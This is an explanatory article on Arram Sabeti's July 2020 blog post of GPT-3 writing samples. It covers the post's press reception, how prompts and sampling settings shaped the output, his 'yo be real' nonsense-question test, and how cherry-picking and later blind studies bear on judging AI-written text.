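# Arram Sabeti's July 2020 post on GPT-3 as a writer of "almost anything"

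## The post, the model behind it and how widely it was read

*GPT-3: An AI that's eerily good at writing almost anything* is a blog post published on 9 July 2020 by Arram Sabeti, the founder of an office-catering company in San Francisco. It presents nine texts, including a detective screenplay, a rap and a user manual, that GPT-3 produced from short openings Sabeti gave it. GPT-3 was then the newest language model from OpenAI, a San Francisco research company. A language model is a program that takes a text from a user, called the prompt, and continues it with words likely to come next. That summer, only people OpenAI had let in could use GPT-3, so most others had to judge it from the examples these testers posted online. MIT Technology Review, The Economist and Nature all drew on Sabeti's examples. ChatGPT, which brought such programs to a mass public, came out more than two years later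 and was developed from a successor to GPT-3.

### Sabeti and the private test

Sabeti had worked in technology companies for over a decade, though never as a researcher. According to Business Insider's *This founder went from scooping ice cream to running a $250 million startup* (2018), he was a community-college student who sold his car at 21, hitched a ride from Orange County to the San Francisco Bay Area and worked at an ice-cream shop while he looked for a way to start a company. He then became the fifth employee of Justin.tv, the live-streaming service that grew into Twitch. Sabeti's *About Me* page lists his duties there as taking out the trash, testing the website and ordering lunches. Ordering lunches was the hard part, and he turned it into a business, ZeroCater, which connects offices with restaurants that can deliver. By 2018 it had sold more than $250 million worth of meals.

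Sabeti no longer ran ZeroCater when GPT-3 came out. Zonebourse, a French financial-data site, lists him as chief executive until August 2018 and chairman from that September, and Y Combinator's *Q&A with Ali Sabeti, CEO and Cofounder of ZeroCater* (2018) shows that Ali Sabeti was chief executive by October. On his blog, Arram Sabeti describes himself as an artist, founder and investor.

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a research paper at the end of May 2020, and on 11 June it invited people to ask for access. Press accounts tend to date the start of the test to mid-July, but some testers must have had access earlier, since Sabeti's post is older. The model ran on OpenAI's computers, and testers used it through an API (application programming interface), sending text over the internet and getting the continuation back. Amanda Askell, a researcher at OpenAI, told Nature for its feature *Robo-writers*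 (2021) that this arrangement brought in revenue and let the company control the model's output and cut off anyone who abused it. A tester like Sabeti could take part without programming by using the Playground, a web page with a text box and a button.

### How GPT-3 continues a text

GPT-3 works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Generating a screenplay or a manual takes many hundreds of these steps.

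Sabeti later published some of GPT-3's token probabilities in a follow-up post, *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. The prompt told the model to answer nonsense questions with "yo be real", and the question was how many bonks are in a quoit. GPT-3 gave the token "yo" a probability of 35.91% and the next most likely token, "A", 17.50%. Starting with "yo", it gave the refusal that the prompt had asked for. When Sabeti typed in "A" instead, the model produced "A quoit has two bonks", so the first token determined whether it went along with the question. The software does not have to choose the most probable token each time, which is why the same prompt can give a different text at every click.

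The probabilities come from training. OpenAI had a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, predict the next token repeatedly across a vast collection of web pages, books and Wikipedia articles. After the predictions, the training procedure adjusted the parameters slightly to give the tokens that actually came next a higher probability in future. A network predicts the text of a press release better if it has learned how press releases usually run, so it can learn the form without being given a definition. *Robo-writers* attributes GPT-3's grasp of grammar, essay structure and genre to this training. Earlier models needed extra training for each task, such as answering trivia questions or correcting grammar, but GPT-3 could often do a new task from the prompt alone.

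GPT-3 stood out mainly for its size. It has 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2, OpenAI's model from the year before, and 17 billion for the next-largest model of its type. The design had changed little. Axios' *Meet the AI that can write* (2020) puts the training text at half a trillion words, while Nature puts it at around 200 billion. The datasets held roughly 500 billion tokens, and since many tokens are only pieces of words, the Axios figure is probably too high.

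### The nine samples

Sabeti's introduction is two paragraphs long. It explains that bold type marks the prompts and that GPT-3 wrote everything else, and it mentions that for about two thirds of the examples he chose the best of a few tries. Then come the samples, in this order:

- a film-noir screenplay under the name of the crime novelist Raymond Chandler, with the boy wizard Harry Potter as a rumpled private eye;
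- a press release in which President Kanye West declares Disneyland the capital of the United States;
- a rap about Harry Potter under the name of Lil Wayne, who takes the side of Slytherin, the house of most of the villains;
- an interview in which the television journalist Anderson Cooper asks West about his run for president, and which ends with the two contradicting each other in a loop;
- "Blood Song", a prose piece under the name of the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, whose monstrous god Nyarlathotep is furious about the last season of *Game of Thrones*;
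- a love song to Harry Potter under the name of Taylor Swift;
- an essay on which start-ups might succeed on Mars, under the name of the investor and essayist Paul Graham;
- a post on free speech for the blog Slate Star Codex, under the name of its author Scott Alexander, that worries at the old phrase about shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre;
- a user manual for the flux capacitor, the time-travel device of the film *Back to the Future*, with a packing list that includes six bobby pins and one chicken.

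None of the famous people named had anything to do with the texts. Three of the nine texts are about Harry Potter and two are about a Kanye West presidency, so a reader can compare how the model handled the same subject in different voices. Nearly all are jokes or work as jokes. The manual is by far the longest.

The introduction also lists guitar tabs, a notation that shows guitarists where to put their fingers, among the things Sabeti had got GPT-3 to write, but the post has no example of one. Several newspapers and magazines later credited Sabeti's experiments with poems about Elon Musk in the style of Dr. Seuss. Those poems are in a follow-up post, *Elon Musk By Dr. Seuss*. The original post links at the bottom to that follow-up and to another, a science-fiction story in seven short chapters. By the end of July Sabeti had published seven follow-ups in all, including two comedy routines,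 a mock essay on whether humans are intelligent, and two posts that test how the wording of a prompt changes the result.

### Three claims

Sabeti's introduction makes three claims of very different size, and it runs them together in a few excited sentences.

Sabeti, a founder with no research background, wrote that GPT-3 was "far more coherent than any AI language system I've ever tried". He did not name the other systems or show any text from them, so readers cannot compare them with GPT-3. But people who knew the older models well also described a jump. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president for research, told Nature that the improvement over GPT-2 was "unsurprising intellectually, but very, very surprising viscerally and emotionally". Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who had spent a long time generating poetry with GPT-2, called the new model "qualitatively different" in *GPT-3*,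 a large collection of the model's creative writing.

Sabeti bases the title's claim about range, "almost anything", on a list of seven kinds of text (songs, stories, press releases, guitar tabs, interviews, essays and technical manuals) and on the nine samples. In the first post, he doesn't name any kind of writing at which GPT-3 failed, so readers have to guess what "almost" excludes.

The last claim is that "full AGI might not be too far away". AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Sabeti presents this as a feeling, hedges it with "might", and gives no argument for getting from funny pastiches to AGI. Although this is by far the largest of the three claims, it takes up only half a sentence, and others dropped it as they passed the post on.

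### Where the post went

The number of people who read the post is unknown, but some of the people who quoted it are easy to trace. In the science-fiction follow-up, *The Eye of Thuban*, Sabeti mentions a friend who initially thought the first post was a joke and that Sabeti had written all of it himself.

The wider press picked up Sabeti's reaction from Twitter, where he had linked to the post and written that "Playing with GPT-3 feels like seeing the future". MIT Technology Review opened its article of 20 July 2020, *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*, with that sentence, said that it pretty much summed up the response on social media, and went on to describe the post's stories, songs, press releases and manuals. The article's full title continues "and completely mindless", so readers could expect it to temper Sabeti's enthusiasm. Two days later Axios used the same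 tweet as its example of an "ecstatic" reaction, without mentioning the post. Axios called Sabeti a developer and MIT Technology Review called him a developer and artist, although he had made his name in catering. "Developer" was probably just the usual term for a person with access to an API.

Blogs and magazines listed or reprinted the samples. Dynamically Typed's *One month in, GPT-3-powered OpenAI API demos take the web by storm*, an issue of a technology newsletter, listed the two Harry Potter songs under music and also mentioned the flux capacitor manual and the Mars essay. The blog of the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a yearly meeting of prize-winning mathematicians and computer scientists with young researchers, published *An AI walks into a bar, and it writes an awesome story*. The post reprinted the start of the Chandler screenplay, part of the Lil Wayne rap, and the Taylor Swift song,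 stopping three lines from the end, where the lyrics turn bawdy. Its writer, who mentioned still being on the waiting list for GPT-3, had to rely on what people with access had published. Literary Hub's *From Hemingway-inspired fan fiction to pun-filled poems* also quoted the screenplay but preferred the Musk poem.

The Economist seems to have done the same. Its article *Bit lit* (2020) opened with the Dr. Seuss poem and later described the Harry Potter detective story. *GPT-3 What's it good for*, Dale's review of that year's coverage, dates the article to 6 August. Business Insider then based a story, *'Your tweets are a blight'*, on the poem and credited both Sabeti and The Economist. The poem's appeal is clear, since OpenAI's program had produced a poem mocking Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI. By August the poem was the most widely circulated piece of Sabeti's GPT-3 writing, although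 it does not appear in his July post.

Sabeti featured less in online forums and programmers' lists. *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a MetaFilter thread that began on 15 July, is about Branwen's collection. Over the following week, commenters mentioned several other GPT-3 experiments, including a story in the style of Neil Gaiman and a mock job interview, but none of them named Sabeti. The programmer swyx (2020) linked to dozens of GPT-3 projects in *gpt3-list* and also gave Branwen's page as the example of creative fiction. Sabeti appears there only for the follow-up of 25 July on nonsense questions, under the heading "Failures". Two cases are thin evidence, but they suggest that people who were already following language models closely went to Branwen first, while Sabeti's short, funny post suited journalists who needed an example that general readers would understand immediately.

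The post also continued to be used as a reference. One university course included it in a reading list about GPT-3 as an illustration of the model's mimicry of style, alongside Branwen's collection and a set of responses by philosophers. In March 2021 *Robo-writers* quoted nearly all of Sabeti's opening paragraph to show how astonished the first testers had been, and identified him, more accurately than the July coverage had, as the founder of a technology start-up. The quotation ends with a full stop after "I feel like I've seen the future", although Sabeti's sentence goes on to mention AGI. The tweet that MIT Technology Review and Axios quoted did not mention AGI either, so readers of all three saw Sabeti's amazement but not the forecast that accompanied it. Online course material from Saylor Academy quotes only the phrases "eerily good" and "amazingly coherent text", and attributes them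 to "one user".

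## How a short prompt set the genre and the voice

Five of the nine samples start with a sentence describing a document, followed by a title and a byline. The love song in Sabeti's first GPT-3 post starts with "Below is a pop song by Taylor Swift about the boy Wizard Harry Potter", followed by the title "Harry Potter" and the byline "By Taylor Swift". Sabeti typed the top of a page on which such a song would appear, not an instruction to write one. GPT-3 predicts the next token, so it continued the page.

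### A sentence, a title and a byline

Each part of the prompt changes which continuations are likely. "Below is a pop song" favours short lines and a refrain over paragraphs. Swift's name favours certain words and feelings, and the rest of the sentence supplies the subject. But the sentence could also introduce a review of the song or a news item about it. A title on its own line makes those less likely, because it usually comes just before the work itself. The body of the work also normally follows a byline.

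GPT-3 responded with a song in an admirer's voice, beginning "Harry's got glasses". When the prompt named Lil Wayne instead, the same title led to boasts and swearing. The two songs show how much a prompt could change the voice while the subject stayed the same. However, Sabeti changed the genre as well as the name, so the songs can't show how much of the difference came from the name alone.

The Paul Graham prompt describes an essay "on paulgraham.com on how to make Mars a startup hub", gives the title "Startups On Mars", and adds the byline. The web address also helps to set the voice, since text that mentions it is likely to be by Graham or about him. The essay uses short declarative sentences and the first person of an investor ("I would even invest"). It follows the title more closely than the description, listing kinds of company that might survive on Mars but hardly discussing how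 a place becomes a hub. The prompt made an essay in Graham's style probable, but not necessarily an accurate one, and the essay proposes selling water from Martian rivers, which don't exist.

Describing a feature in the prompt did not guarantee that GPT-3 would produce it. For the first Dr. Seuss poem, Sabeti specified an ABAB rhyme scheme in the prompt and gave the model real Seuss poems as context. After several hours of retries, he still called the structure "inconsistent at best".

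Earlier models needed extra training for each task, called fine-tuning, which often took thousands of examples and changed the model's parameters. A prompt leaves the parameters unchanged and affects the output only while it remains within the context window, the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could take into account. Sabeti could therefore switch from a rap to a user manual by replacing a few lines of the prompt.

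### Temperature and the two penalties

The prompt determines the probabilities, and the settings determine how the software picks from them. GPT-3 first gives every possible token i a score, z_i. The software turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature, T:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

The sum runs over all the tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. When you divide one token's probability by another's, the sum cancels out, so their ratio at temperature T is their ratio at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T.

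In the question about bonks and quoits, "yo" had a probability of 35.91%, 2.05 times that of "A", at 17.50%. These are presumably the values at a temperature (T) of 1, since Sabeti had set the temperature to zero, where adjusted figures would have shown "yo" at 100%. At T = 0.5 the ratio is 2.05 squared, or about 4.2, and at T = 0.1 it is about 1,300. As T approaches 0, the probability of "yo" approaches 100%. The formula can't be used at exactly zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token instead. Sabeti used zero for factual questions and higher values for fiction, where he wanted less predictable words.

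Two more settings discourage repetition, and OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the formula for both. The frequency penalty lowers a token's score by a fixed amount for each time the token has already appeared, while the presence penalty lowers it only once, however often the token has appeared. Sabeti turned up the presence penalty near the end of a comedy sketch, when the model kept adding lines of dialogue without reaching an ending.

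### Four openings for one story

In a follow-up post on GPT-3, Sabeti tested how much a small change in the descriptive sentence mattered. He put one of four sentences above the same invented title and author, "They Come From The Earth" by John Vickersonik. He listed the sentences in order of the quality he expected, from best to worst. The first introduced "an award winning short story", and the second left out the award. The third sounded like a careless amateur: "I wrote this short story plz enjoy". The last presented the story as coming from fanfiction.net, where fans post their own fiction.

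He published the openings of five stories for each. He gives the temperature as 75, presumably meaning 0.75, and the frequency penalty as 1.

Sabeti reported that the results matched his expectations. From the "award winning" stories he quoted a sentence in which a crowd gathers to see a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". In his example from the fanfiction.net group, children run home to tell their parents about something strange in the ground, and the parents call scientists. He also found more mistakes in that group, and the published texts include "undergound" and a missing apostrophe in "planets activities".

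This result is plausible because GPT-3 was trained to predict likely text, whether or not it was good. A careless story is a likely continuation of a careless opening, so even a model that could write better would be predicting correctly if it wrote badly after "plz enjoy".

The test is a weak measurement, though, because Sabeti alone judged the quality, knew which prompt had produced each story, and had already predicted the order. The groups also overlap in quality. One fanfiction.net story, about a hungry hunter with a can of beans who hears something squelching towards him, is more tightly written than the "award winning" story that rambles in a very long sentence about death.

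Sabeti described the stories as the first five results for each prompt, without cherry-picking. But he had left out four of the 24 outputs because they were things like summaries and copyright notices, not stories. Even with all three parts of the prompt, GPT-3 produced the wrong kind of document one time in six. He did not say which prompts those four came from, so nobody can tell whether "award winning" also made GPT-3 more likely to write a story at all.

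### The "yo be real" test

Sabeti ran his other experiment with wording in response to a criticism. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the software engineer Kevin Lacker found that the model did well on trivia but gave serious answers to absurd questions, such as that a foot has two eyes and a blade of grass has one. Lacker had used OpenAI's standard question-and-answer prompt, which contained five sensible questions with straight answers. He pointed out that it had no examples of nonsense and that a different prompt might change the model's behaviour drastically.

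Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then wrote a prompt that described a conversation with "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and included two nonsense questions as examples. For *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Sabeti extended this prompt to eight sensible and five nonsensical examples, set the temperature to zero, and tried dozens of new questions.

GPT-3 answered an early question, "How does a computer hard drive work?", with "yo be real". Sabeti noticed that both examples in the prompt beginning with "How" were nonsense questions. He added two sensible "How" questions, about changing a tire and about radios, and asked again. This time the model explained that a hard drive stores data on a spinning disk. He kept the longer prompt for the rest of the test and counted the hard-drive question as a success.

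| Questions | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Common factual questions | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated questions | 8 of 10 |
| Questions about physically impossible things | 6 of 6 |
| Questions nobody could answer | 5 of 10 |
| **All sensible questions in Sabeti's total** | **29 of 36** |
| **Nonsense questions** | **14 of 15** |
| Sensible rewrites of the nonsense examples (not in the total) | 2 of 8 |
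| Sensible control questions (not in the total) | 5 of 5 |

These scores measure only whether the model treated a question as sensible. It accepted all six questions about physically impossible things, but Sabeti marked four of its answers wrong, including a "Yes" to whether a bulldozer fits inside a breadbox.

The total of 36 sensible questions excludes thirteen others. Eight were rewrites of the nonsense examples in the prompt, and the model misjudged six of them. One example asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and the model then answered "yo be real" even to "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" The other five were controls that resembled nonsense questions from the test, and the model judged all of them correctly. Including all thirteen lowers the score for sensible questions from 81% to 73%. The lower score is somewhat harsh, since Sabeti wrote the rewrites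 to find the weak spot and kept trying new ones when they failed.

The rewrites suggest that the model was partly matching words. The controls show that it was also doing something else, because it rejected a question about a foot's eyes but correctly answered the same question about a chicken's eyes.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. Davis (2022) used a similar prompt that also allowed "I don't know", and published every question he tried with it. When asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, an odd but meaningful question, the model answered "yo be real". It answered "I don't know" to whether someone could put a tomato on top of a driver's license. Davis concluded from this small sample that the model did better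 than chance but was "certainly not reliable".

### When a failure counts against the model

Sabeti concluded from these experiments that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". Branwen held the same view and added that badly chosen settings or too few examples could also cause a failure.

If being able to do a task means that some prompt gets the model to do it, one real success is enough to show the ability, and no single failure can rule it out. Sabeti's hard-drive question is a good example. He forced the answer to begin with "A" even before he changed the prompt, and the model continued with a correct statement about magnetic storage. The model had the information, but the prompt had made another reply more probable, so anyone who stopped at the first answer would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

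Taken strictly, the principle means that no number of failures could count against a claim that GPT-3 can do something, including the claim that it can write almost anything, because there is always another prompt to try. An argument two years later illustrates the problem. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had used GPT-3's replies to absurd questions as evidence that it understood nothing, and *contra hofstadter on gpt 3 nonsense* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, answered with the "yo be real" prompt. One commenter tried that prompt, and the model dismissed a question about President Warren Harding's great-grandparents as nonsense. Another reran it, got names, and blamed the earlier result on "bad sampling". But the names changed from one run to the next, and the second commenter conceded that the model was guessing at most of them. The rerun also gave the wrong answer about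 whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla, which the first run had got right.

A better prompt can also make the task easier. Another commenter in the same discussion argued that nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a reader starts out giving one a very low probability, perhaps 1 in 10,000. Announcing them in the prompt might raise that to 1 in 3. These figures are guesses, but to become 80% sure that a question is nonsense, a reader starting from 1 in 10,000 needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 40,000. Starting from 1 in 3, a factor of 8 is enough, and a crude clue such as two words that rarely occur together might supply it. Cammarata and Sabeti's finding that GPT-3 could often object to nonsense when warned therefore does not contradict Lacker's finding that it did not object without warning.

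The principle is safer if the search for a better prompt has a limit. A tester can adjust the prompt as much as they like, then leave it unchanged and report every result on new questions. Sabeti did this for most of his test, but not for the hard-drive question, where he could repair the prompt only because he already knew the question made sense. A user who doesn't know the answer can't tell that the prompt needs work. If many different, carefully written prompts all fail in the same way, the problem is more likely to be the model than the prompt.

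### How much wording matters for newer models

Companies now also train their models on instructions and suitable replies, so a user can ask for a pop song instead of imitating the top of a page. For questions with a correct answer, wording also seems to matter less in strong models. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models 1,037 questions from the American law-school entrance test with three different prompts: a bare request, an expert role with a method to follow, and an order to reply with one letter only. GPT-5 got 98.8% right with the first and 98.6% with each of the others. Scores this high leave little room for a better prompt to help, but a worse one could have lowered them by much more than 0.2 percentage points.

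Some of the sensitivity to wording that researchers measured in earlier models may have come from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 phrasings on seven instruction-trained models. On one set of science questions, Google's small model Gemma 2 ranged in accuracy from 25% to 90% under a rigid automatic scoring method. When another language model judged the answers by their meaning, the standard deviation across phrasings fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. Wording still mattered somewhat. When people checked a sample of answers from all six tests, the 12 phrasings led to the same verdict, right or wrong, on 73% of the questions.

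Others still see sensitivity to wording as a real weakness. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) says that instruction training raises average performance but leaves this sensitivity largely intact, though that view rests partly on earlier studies whose findings Hua and colleagues dispute. Small models can still be fragile. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) reports tests of how often three of them gave way under pressure in the prompt. Compared with a reference wording, 12 alternative wordings lowered the rate by 13 to 29 percentage points on average.

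In open-ended writing, which was most of what Sabeti did, the wording of the prompt still makes a large difference. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 runs of each. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in originality, the choice of model for 41%, and chance differences between runs of the same prompt for 11%. Each score averaged all the ideas in a response, typically dozens, which removes some of the chance variation, so single stories probably vary more between runs.

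*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports the closest modern counterpart to the "award winning" test. Zhou and Ackerman told seven models that they were either "world-class" or "skilled" at a writing task, and had a panel of language models compare the results. Leaving out ties, the "world-class" version won 61% of the comparisons overall and 74% for essays. A plain appeal to do well, tested against the same prompt without it, won 77%. The panel's judgments may not match human taste, but they were made blind, unlike Sabeti's. The result makes his ranking more believable, although with five stories per prompt, an advantage of that size could easily disappear or look much bigger than it is.

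## How choosing among outputs changes what the samples show

In the introduction to his first GPT-3 post, Sabeti said he had chosen among outputs. He sometimes "had to click generate a few times", and for about two thirds of the examples, or about six of the nine texts, he showed the best of a few tries. He did not say which texts these were or how many tries each one took, and he published none of the texts he rejected.

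The other three texts may not be first outputs either. Clicking the button again could mean replacing a bad text or extending a good one that had stopped too early. Readers without access to GPT-3 could not run the prompts to check, and those with access would have had to guess the temperature, which the first post does not give.

Sabeti also chose which prompts to show. He introduced the nine texts as "some of my favorites", so there were others, including the missing guitar tabs. If a prompt had failed on every try, it would not appear in the post.

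### What a few tries can do

Suppose that a share p of the outputs from a prompt are good enough to publish. The chance that n tries all fail is (1−p)^n, so the chance of getting at least one good output is

1 − (1−p)^n

This assumes that each try is a fresh draw, so it doesn't apply at a temperature of zero.

Sabeti gave no figure for p, but two other early testers who had generated a lot of text with GPT-2 gave rough ones. One, a programmer, had GPT-3 write jokes in the form of tweets and estimated that 30 to 40% were usable, compared with 5 to 10% from GPT-2. The other had needed to read 50 to 100 GPT-2 poems to find one worth showing, but only three to five from GPT-3 once the prompt was right. Each tester was giving an impression of their own results, but their estimates roughly agree.

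| Share of good outputs | One try | Best of three | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% |
| 40% | 40% | 78% | 92% |

If each try has a 30% chance of being good, three tries produce at least one good output 66% of the time, and five tries do so 83% of the time. Someone who sees only the chosen text can't tell whether it came from a model that succeeds 30% of the time and had three tries or one that succeeds 66% of the time and had a single try. Sabeti's samples therefore show what GPT-3 could produce, but a reader would need to see the failures too to know what it usually produced. The later test of four story prompts was the closest he came to unselected output.

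Still, "a few tries" puts some limit on how bad the model could have been. If only 10% of its outputs were good and Sabeti tried each of six prompts five times, he would get at least one good output for every prompt only about one time in 200. At 30%, he would do so about a third of the time. So if Sabeti's description is accurate, the post is decent evidence that GPT-3 had a much higher success rate than the testers reported for GPT-2. The evidence is weaker if he dropped a lot of prompts that never worked, which is possible given his phrase "some of my favorites".

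### From whole texts to single lines

In the follow-up GPT-3 posts, Sabeti chose much more often, because he was choosing among lines or short passages. For the science-fiction story "The Eye of Thuban", he generated a few sentences at a time and regenerated anything he didn't like. The story took about four hours. He usually rejected a passage because it was boring or contradicted the story so far, for example by moving a character to a different planet.

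The first of those reasons matters for his claim that GPT-3 was unusually coherent. Deleting the contradictions removes the best evidence of how often the model failed to keep a story consistent, so readers can't learn much about this from the finished text. Sabeti disclosed his part in the story with the byline "By GPT-3 and Arram Sabeti", and he recommended the model as a tool to use with a human editor. People still work this way. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes human steering as a feasible way to build long works out of shorter AI excerpts, and mentions start-ups such as Sudowrite that help people write whole books with AI.

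The Dr. Seuss poems about Elon Musk needed even more intervention. GPT-3 was bad at rhyme. Sabeti spent hours on retries and sometimes changed the prompt partway through a poem to bring in a new theme. His post leaves out the real Seuss poems he had given the model as context, so a reader who copied the visible prompt would not be running the same test.

Comedy was easier. For a routine in which Jerry Seinfeld and Eddie Murphy complain about San Francisco, Sabeti picked the funniest answers a sentence or two at a time, but reported that almost all of them were funny and coherent. For a sketch about the Google founder Larry Page answering questions on the forum Reddit, he reran lines until he found them funny, and most needed few reruns. He also saved some funny lines that didn't fit and put them back in later, so he was choosing the order of the material as well as which parts to keep. He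 published an alternative ending to this sketch, though he rarely showed outputs he hadn't chosen.

### Sixty choices

The Reddit sketch is close to 60 lines long. Suppose Sabeti had two options for each of 60 lines and always kept the funnier one. After reading only 120 lines, he would have picked one of 2^60 (about 1.15 quintillion) possible sequences of choices. Each choice also changes the text that GPT-3 continues from, so the options for line 30 depend on what he kept in the first 29.

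Choosing line by line is effective because it stops failures from accumulating. Sabeti's description of the Seinfeld routine suggests that about 90% of the lines were funny. If each line succeeds or fails independently at that rate, a 60-line sketch with no selection would be funny throughout about once in 560 attempts. If Sabeti replaces each dud as it appears, he gets a sketch that is funny throughout after reading about 67 lines. Independence is a simplification, since a good opening probably makes later lines better, but the example shows how about seven replacements can make a usually successful model look consistently successful.

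Sabeti insisted in several of these posts that GPT-3 had written every word apart from the prompts. With "The Eye of Thuban" he was partly answering the friend who had suspected him of writing the first post himself. He also searched the web for about a dozen phrases from the story and found no copying.

There is no reason to doubt the statement, and it rules out an important kind of cheating, since rewriting weak lines can make any model look good. Someone who only accepts or rejects lines still depends on the model to produce a good one eventually. Despite the figure of 2^60, Sabeti did not write the sketch, because GPT-3 generated every option he chose between.

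But the statement covers less than it seems to, because "prompt" could include words typed in the middle of a text. In the Reddit sketch, Sabeti added "Larry leaves the room" himself because the model wouldn't change the scene. A reader who learns that GPT-3 wrote every word may also conclude that it would have written this sketch if left alone, which is very unlikely. Sabeti judged what was funny, what fitted and when to stop. The finished texts are good evidence of what GPT-3 could do with an attentive editor, which was a useful ability, but they can't show how much of the editor's work the model could have done itself.

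### Poems picked by people and poems picked at random

Köbis and Mossink (2020) measured the effect of selection directly in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*. They gave GPT-2 the first two lines of poems by professional poets such as Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and had it produce several continuations of each. One group of judges saw the continuations that the two researchers agreed were best, while another saw continuations picked at random from the same outputs. The judges saw ten pairs, each with a human poem and a GPT-2 poem, and could earn 50 euro cents for correctly identifying which was which.

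The 96 judges who saw the picked poems averaged 5.37 correct answers out of 10, not significantly better than the 5 expected from guessing. The 89 who saw the random ones averaged 6.55. The model and the opening lines were the same in both cases, so picking the best poem removed about three quarters of the judges' advantage over chance.

Selection did less to make readers like the poems. When 384 other people chose the poem they preferred from each pair, they chose the human poem 66.9% of the time against random GPT-2 poems and 62.3% of the time against picked ones. A picked poem could pass as human much more easily than beat a poem by Angelou. These results come from a weaker model than Sabeti's and from one choice per poem, which is closest to what he did in the first post. Choosing every line, as he did later, would presumably have a larger effect.

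*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, describes a similar experiment with haiku. Readers couldn't tell human and AI haiku apart, and they rated AI haiku made with human intervention the most beautiful.

### GPT-3 without cherry-picking

OpenAI had already run a test of GPT-3 in which a program formatted and selected the outputs to prevent people from cherry-picking. For its 2020 paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the company took 25 headlines and subheadings from a news site and had GPT-3 write articles of about 200 words to go with them. The prompt included three earlier news articles because GPT-3 otherwise tended to treat a headline as a tweet and write replies to it.

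About 80 people in the United States then judged whether each article came from a human or a machine. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were right 86% of the time with a deliberately bad model, so they were paying attention, and 76% of the time with the smallest ordinary version of GPT-3. A second test with articles of about 500 words also gave 52%.

This is better evidence about GPT-3's usual output than anything in Sabeti's first post. It is also favourable to GPT-3, because its articles were about as hard to spot as GPT-2's hand-picked poems, even though nobody picked the best ones. However, writing a short news story is a much narrower task than writing "almost anything", and the 52% is an average over very different articles. For the most convincing article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, 12% of judgments were right. For the least convincing,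 in which a television host repeats "You can change your mind" three times in a row, 61% were right. If OpenAI had published only the Methodist article, readers would have thought GPT-3 wrote much better than it usually did.

The paper also prints four uncurated poems. That is a small sample, but readers can compare the poems to see how much the quality varies, which they can't do with the single outputs Sabeti selected.

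### When selection stopped being necessary

By 2024, AI poems no longer had to be hand-picked for ordinary readers to take them for human work. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. They gave no instructions beyond a one-line request and used the first five poems generated for each poet. Each of 1,634 participants then saw five poems by one of the poets and five generated in that poet's style.

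Participants correctly judged whether a poem was by a human or an AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and were more likely to label AI poems as human than poems that people had written. In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, and the AI poems scored higher on all but originality. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler and easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for AI incoherence. Most participants had little experience of poetry, with 90% reading it a few times a year at most.

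Ernest Davis, who had earlier tested GPT-3 on odd questions, replied with *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). His view is compatible with the experiment's results, since a poem can be banal and still pass as human, and may even pass more easily because it is banal. Unselected samples show what the model usually produces, but someone still has to judge whether it is good, and inexperienced readers and critics can disagree completely.

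*Creating a digital poet* (2026) reports a newer test in which readers also performed near chance at telling human poems from AI poems. Fifty humanities students and graduates each judged six randomly drawn poems, three by established poets and three by Naomi Efron, an AI poet the researchers had developed in a workshop. The readers labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems as human. Porter and Machery had already got a similar result without a workshop, using AI poems generated from one-line requests.

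How well people can tell AI writing from human writing depends a great deal on the reader and the kind of text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such tests, includes one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. But *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports that expert readers were right more than 87.6% of the time in English and four other languages. These readers found news articles and student essays much easier to identify than tweets, summaries or Wikipedia-style text, although GPT-3's news articles had fooled OpenAI's participants.

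AI models are now even better at detecting AI-written text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that, in tests on 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. So even when ordinary readers score no better than chance, a text may contain many signs of its origin that they don't know how to spot.

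## How general GPT-3's writing ability was

Sabeti picked most of the nine samples from several tries, so any faults left in them were either common or too small to bother him. This makes the samples a useful test of his claim that GPT-3 could write "almost anything".

### What the samples got right

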